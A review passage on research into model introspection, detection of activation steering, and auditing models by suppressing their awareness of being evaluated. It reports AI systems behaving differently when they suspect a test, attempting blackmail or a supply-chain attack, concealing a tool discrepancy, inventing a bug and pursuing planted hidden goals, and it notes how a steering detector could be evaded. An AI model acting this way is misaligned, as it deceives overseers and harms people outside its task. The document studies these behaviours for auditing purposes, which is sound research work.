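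The Qwen model's activations also carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the number the model favoured. A perfect score would be log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and guessing would give 0. The score was 1.05 bits with the document about introspection and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. With the introspection document, the model identified "programming" and "truth" almost every time, but it also often gave those answers when a different concept had been injected. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

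### Training models to detect steering

Training makes detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injected vectors for 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections, up from 7.9 per cent before training. It named the concept 71.2 per cent of the time and reported no injections when there were none.

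Rivera and Africa explain why detection should be learnable with a formula for how much a vector v, added at strength α, stands out from ordinary variation:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, and Σ describes how activations normally vary between prompts. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Adding 1 to the first gives a ratio of 0.5, while adding 1 to the second gives a ratio of 2, so the same change stands out four times as much in the number that usually varies less. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from near zero at strengths below 1 to over 90 per cent at a strength of 2.

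The trained detector recognised vectors from other extraction methods only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference-of-means vectors used in training. It detected 91 per cent of the vectors from a logistic regression probe but only 1 per cent of those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. A researcher could therefore evade such a detector by using an extraction method that produces a vector in a different direction.

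Detecting a vector also did not help models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions. After detection training, the success rate of steering rose in every model, from 21.2 to 34.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced garbled text, whereas the trained models fluently gave the wrong answer the vector promoted.

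The training rewarded models for reporting the vector, not for counteracting it, so these results don't rule out that models could learn to resist steering. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1 per cent, and Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. This damage makes the models poor guides to how a capable model that could detect steering would behave.

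### Introspection or a general sense that something is odd

The main dispute is over what a correct report of an injection shows about the model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two requirements for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on information that the input alone doesn't provide, and the model must represent something about its own internal states rather than only use them to produce an answer.

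Another kind of introspection test fails the first requirement. In these tests, models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple probes given only the input words predicted the labels about as well as the models did. When they trained the labelling probe on shuffled labels, so that its output no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what always guessing the most common label would achieve.

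Concept injection meets the first requirement, because the input is the same with or without the vector. But every injected trial in Lindsey's test was also unusual, so a model that detected only that something was odd would answer the same way as one that detected the injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they often reported an injection on these trials too.

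The researchers then gave the models three answers to choose from: an injection, a manipulated prompt or no intervention. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's answers in per cent for a version of the prompt written as a conversation.

| What the researchers did | "No intervention" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a vector | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
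| Added text about an obsession | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

After an injection, Llama reported an intervention 78 per cent of the time but was almost equally likely to choose either kind. This supports Singh and colleagues' view that the model responds to anomalies in general. But the text about an obsession raised reports of an intervention only from 34 to 45 per cent, a small increase for a model that responds to anomalies in general. Llama also answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after the added text. With this prompt, it seems to have had some information about which intervention had occurred, but too little to identify it reliably. With the prompt that Singh and colleagues used for their main results, its answers were close to chance.

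Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulated prompt also changes the activations, so a model could have access to the change and still be wrong about where it came from. They add that a signal that carries no content can't explain how a model picks the right concept from a list. But they accept that a simpler process could explain it, since the injected concept might persist in the cache, where later layers read it like any other information. They therefore claim only that the model can report specific interventions, not that it monitors its own states.

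Lindsey's results can support either side. Opus 4.1 could name an injected word and also copy out the sentence it had been reading, which suggests that it didn't simply confuse the injection with its input. But two other results are consistent with the model detecting unusual activity. Random vectors also led to reports of an injection in 9 of 100 trials, though these vectors were much larger. The negatives of concept vectors, at a suitable strength, were about as effective as the originals, although the words the model named followed no clear pattern.

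Rivera and Africa's detector flagged only 6 per cent of random vectors, so it is not a general anomaly detector. But its training data included random vectors, and Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can install a mechanism that the original model lacked.

Replications on open models have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success by Lindsey's strict criteria, because the vectors that reliably made the model name the concept also turned its text into nonsense. *Introspection or entropy* accepts that such reports can be accurate and depend on the model's internal state, but questions whether this amounts to introspection. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He concludes that other factors, including models' tendency to deny having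 mental states, account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. Since outsiders can't run these tests on the most promising models, he argues that researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models are different.

This dispute matters less for safety tests that use edits, because a general sense that something is odd could change a model's behaviour even if the model can't identify the cause.

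### Tests that could separate the explanations

Accurate reports of interventions do not by themselves show that a model notices it has been edited. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could report an intervention whenever an activation's length passed a threshold. The rule would often be right, but it would represent nothing about the model's own processing. Researchers could test for such a rule by injecting vectors that leave the activation's length unchanged, which the rule would miss, and by finding ordinary prompts that produce unusually long activations, which it would flag.

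Singh and colleagues also suggest checking whether the model uses the signal for anything besides answering the question. A model that represents its processing as abnormal might become less confident in its answers or check them more carefully. The signal should respond to different kinds of abnormal processing, not only to the vectors in one experiment. Even a model that passed the three-way test might have learned to recognise typical signs of steering, so Singh and colleagues also want evidence about the mechanism.

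*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests models on ordinary benchmark questions with stricter controls. It changes part of the residual stream, an attention head or a sparse autoencoder feature, then asks the model what changed. It compares the model's reports with those it gives after sham edits and after other edits that affect the output similarly, and with what an observer could infer from the visible text. Across more than 78,000 measurements, none of the eight open-weight models reported the edits well enough to count as detection. The largest had 15 billion parameters, so the result doesn't rule out detection in the larger models where other researchers have reported it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest also checking whether the signal in Qwen's late layers differs between an injected vector and a manipulated prompt, but they have not done so.

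## Using edits to audit models before release

Developers test a model before release by giving it opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to blackmail an executive. If the model recognises the scenario as a test, it may behave better than it would with real users, so good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that the model is safe.

This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is now common. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview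 Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of growth.

A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models, but that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse.

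During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which spreads malicious code through software that others rely on, against real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in simulated replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Auditors could investigate this by suppressing that awareness and repeating the test.

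### The audit procedure

An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. Read the activations during the test and look for a sign that the model recognises it.
2. Suppress that sign by ablating the directions that carry it or by steering away from them.
3. Run the same prompts again, many times, and check that the sign is gone.
4. Compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in unedited runs and in runs with a control edit, which changes the activations by a similar amount but removes unrelated concepts.

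Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 unedited runs, 4 of 100 runs with the control edit and 12 of 100 runs with its recognition suppressed. The best estimate of the effect of suppressing recognition is then 8 percentage points, because general disruption accounts for the other 3 points of the 11-point increase.

For the first step, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* turns the J-lens, which lists the words an activation favours, into a single score:

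score = mean log p("fictional", "simulation") − mean log p(100 unrelated words)

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens score with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into sentences. The NLA method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of the other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. Rewriting test prompts to look like real requests lowered the average score in all eleven sets of tests, though the drop was statistically significant in only eight.

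The score is still a rough guide. Twelve of sixteen evaluations scored higher than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than its internal chat conversations. In the other six, either the model didn't recognise that it was being tested or the two chosen words didn't capture that recognition.

The second step needs some care when the directions overlap, as those for "fake" and "faker" probably do. With the directions as the columns of V, the pseudoinverse from the concept swaps can remove them together:

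h′ = h − VV†h

For h = (3.6, 0.8, 5) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing the part of h that lies in the span of the two directions leaves (0, 0, 5). Subtracting the component along each direction separately would remove the overlap twice and give (−1.68, −1.44, 5).

### Blackmail after the ablation

Gurnee and colleagues applied the procedure to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail scenario. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, as well as "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair. The researchers collected 28 tokens similar to "fake" and "fictional", including "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock". They ablated the J-lens vectors for these tokens in the middle layers at every position, and ran each of six prompts 30 times with and without the edit.

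| | Unedited | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the edit had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 10,000 chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But six versions of one scenario are not enough to estimate how often the same would happen in other scenarios.

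It is less certain that the edit worked by removing Sonnet's recognition of the test. Sonnet attempted no blackmail in the roughly 52 unedited runs where it never said the scenario was a test. At the rate in the ablated runs, about four attempts would be expected. Sonnet may have recognised the test without saying so in those 52 runs, or the ablation may have removed something else that restrained it.

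The second possibility is a serious one because the list includes "fake", which also appeared in the J-lens when Opus 4.5 recognised planted search results and when Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. Ablating "fake" could therefore weaken a model's representation of its own dishonesty as well as its recognition of a test. The comparison with unedited runs above can't separate these effects. A useful control would ablate 28 equally active vectors unrelated to tests. A second would ablate only the vectors for words such as "benchmark" and "simulation", which have less to do with deceit.

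Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that an ablation can make a model behave worse without hiding a test from it. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The model then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it. To find out why, they ablated J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" in both the trained and the original model. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more dishonest answers.

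| Test | Original | Original, ablated | Trained | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-play with a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the original model served as a control, and the ablation removed only what training had added. In the second test, the ablation also made the original model more deceptive. An auditor who saw only the rise from 0.38 to 0.48 might conclude that the model had been hiding a tendency to deceive, when in fact the edit had removed concepts that normally help it be honest.

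### Natural language autoencoders in the Opus 4.6 audit

Reading can also help auditors diagnose a behaviour they have already seen. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this behaviour with NLAs, whose descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka" appeared.

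To check this, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it. The investigation also led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. This data is the best corroboration because anyone can inspect it without trusting the NLA.

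In a second case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a similar case, it listed "hiding" before the wrong result came back and "secret" just after. "Hiding" is weak evidence of concealment, because the system prompt had described tool calls as private.

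The audit also found evaluation awareness that the model did not express. According to AI Beat (2026), NLA descriptions showed it in 16 to 26 per cent of samples from evaluations, compared with under 1 per cent of real user interactions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the 26 per cent figure comes from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

Nobody can check such readings against what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the readings changed as they should, and found that more realistic prompts lowered them. This supports the measurement, but the model's activations might still encode only that a prompt looks artificial, and the NLA's verbaliser might infer the rest.

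### Finding a planted misalignment

Researchers can test an auditing method properly if they know what is wrong with the model. Marks and colleagues therefore trained a model to believe that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model tries to satisfy these biases and hides that it is doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated agent look for the root cause of this model's behaviour. Agents with NLAs found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent for agents with other interpretability tools, according to AI Beat. The NLA agents could succeed without access to the data that had caused the misalignment, which matters because outside auditors may not have it. But they missed the motivation in at least 85 per cent of attempts, so finding nothing would be poor evidence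 that a model has no hidden goal.

The J-lens also picked up this model's objective. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" often appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective, and the logit lens didn't find either word in the misaligned model. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. In a real audit, "reward" would be one word in a long list mostly about being an assistant.

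In a second planted case, the readout appeared before the behaviour did. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had first been trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks, and had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and started its reply with the word "I". The J-lens listed words such as "fake" and "secretly", which were almost absent in a comparison model. But these words were already common after the model had learned from the documents, before reinforcement learning, so they may have reflected what it had learned about cheating as much as an intention to cheat.

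To see whether an agent could use these word lists, Gurnee and colleagues had one assess 18 claims about Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. On four transcripts, the agent did about as well with the J-lens as with NLAs. It did worse with the J-lens on the other two, scoring 4.5 out of 10 compared with 10.0 on a transcript about gaming a reward, and 6.0 compared with 9.9 on the one with the switch to Russian. The comparison favours NLAs because the correct answers came from the original NLA study. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a broader test, AuditBench, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours.

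Individual neurons might serve the same purpose. An auditor could compare which neurons activate in a fine-tuned model and in the original, then examine the words promoted by the neurons that differ. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons compared better with trained methods at steering than at detection, so neurons may be more useful for testing a suspected behaviour than for ruling one out.

An auditor could test a suspected objective by ablating "reward" and "bias" in the model from Marks and colleagues and checking whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes.

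### Recognition by another route

A clean result after suppression can also mislead, because the model may still recognise the test. Ablating J-lens vectors leaves most of each activation in place, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space. The fall in spoken awareness from 71 to 3 per cent doesn't show that the model stopped recognising the test, since ablating "test"-related words makes a model less likely to write them either way.

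Auditors should check whether the model still recognises the evaluation, using a method that played no part in the edit. If they ablate J-lens vectors, they could check with an NLA or a probe. They could also add an obvious clue, such as a line stating that the scenario is an evaluation, and see whether it still changes the model's behaviour. If it does, the edit has not fully stopped recognition from affecting behaviour.

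A model that noticed the edit would have good reason to think it was in a test, although models seldom report steering unless someone asks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that if developers reward models for harmless-looking descriptions of their activations, the models may learn to produce such descriptions, and auditors would lose the signal they depend on.

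### Whether steering will stop working

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that developers should prepare for steering to fail, especially as a remedy for evaluation awareness. Steering is useful only if it is strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it and weak enough that the model stays coherent. The post suggests that this range narrows as models become more capable.

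The author tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models by trying to make them answer "What type of bird is a caracara?" incorrectly. The correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. At each strength, the author measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model could still solve. Smaller models had a range of strengths at which they said "owl" and could still program. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two other questions, about a capital city and a planet, this range again shrank with model size among the three smaller models.

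The experiment used only one simple kind of vector and three questions. With five programming problems, a single failure lowers the score by 20 points, so the edge of the window is imprecise. The first vector also contrasted two wrong answers, so it did nothing specific to remove "falcon". In the comments, the author suggests that larger models may store facts more redundantly, and that making a model state a particular falsehood is probably harder than other uses of steering. One commenter reports that a different method, which works on the weights, showed no clear decline with size on Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters.

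Results on other models don't show a general decline either. Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps worked more often on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Jalal-Kamali steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 smoothly over a wide range of strengths, although the post cites the same model as one that can recover from steering. Removing a recognition may also be easier than inserting a false fact, because the edit doesn't have to supply a specific wrong answer.

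The most relevant evidence comes from Opus 4.6. When researchers steered it towards or away from the idea of a test, the J-lens score moved in the intended direction in all six sets of evaluations. But the steering vector may have contained the directions for "fictional" and "simulation", so the score could have moved even if the model's beliefs and behaviour didn't change. The Sonnet 4.5 ablation is better evidence because it changed both the model's reasoning and its actions, but that model is older, dating from September 2025.

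The post supports its timing by citing the evaluator Apollo Research, which found that evaluation awareness complicated its tests of Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that this awareness partly explained Opus 4.6's low rates of deception. These remarks show that the need to suppress evaluation awareness has grown quickly, but not that models have become harder to steer. A direct test of that would measure the window for evaluation awareness itself in successive models of the same family.

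### The case for suppressing recognition

The alternatives also have weaknesses. More realistic prompts reduce evaluation awareness but don't eliminate it. The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring, but monitoring finds some problems only after real users have access to the model.

Auditors can also use suppression to measure how much recognition changes behaviour and in which direction, which cheema found missing from Anthropic's report. If suppression brings out misbehaviour, auditors can check the result by using the edited transcripts to learn what the model might do and why, then looking for the same behaviour in unedited runs with other prompts. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that its surroundings are simulated.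 A similar rule makes sense for edited models, provided that the control edit doesn't produce the same behaviour.

The method can also produce evidence in a model's favour. In most of the ablated runs, Sonnet 4.5 still refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons, such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". Those refusals are better evidence of how it would behave in a real company than refusals it gave after writing that the scenario was a test.
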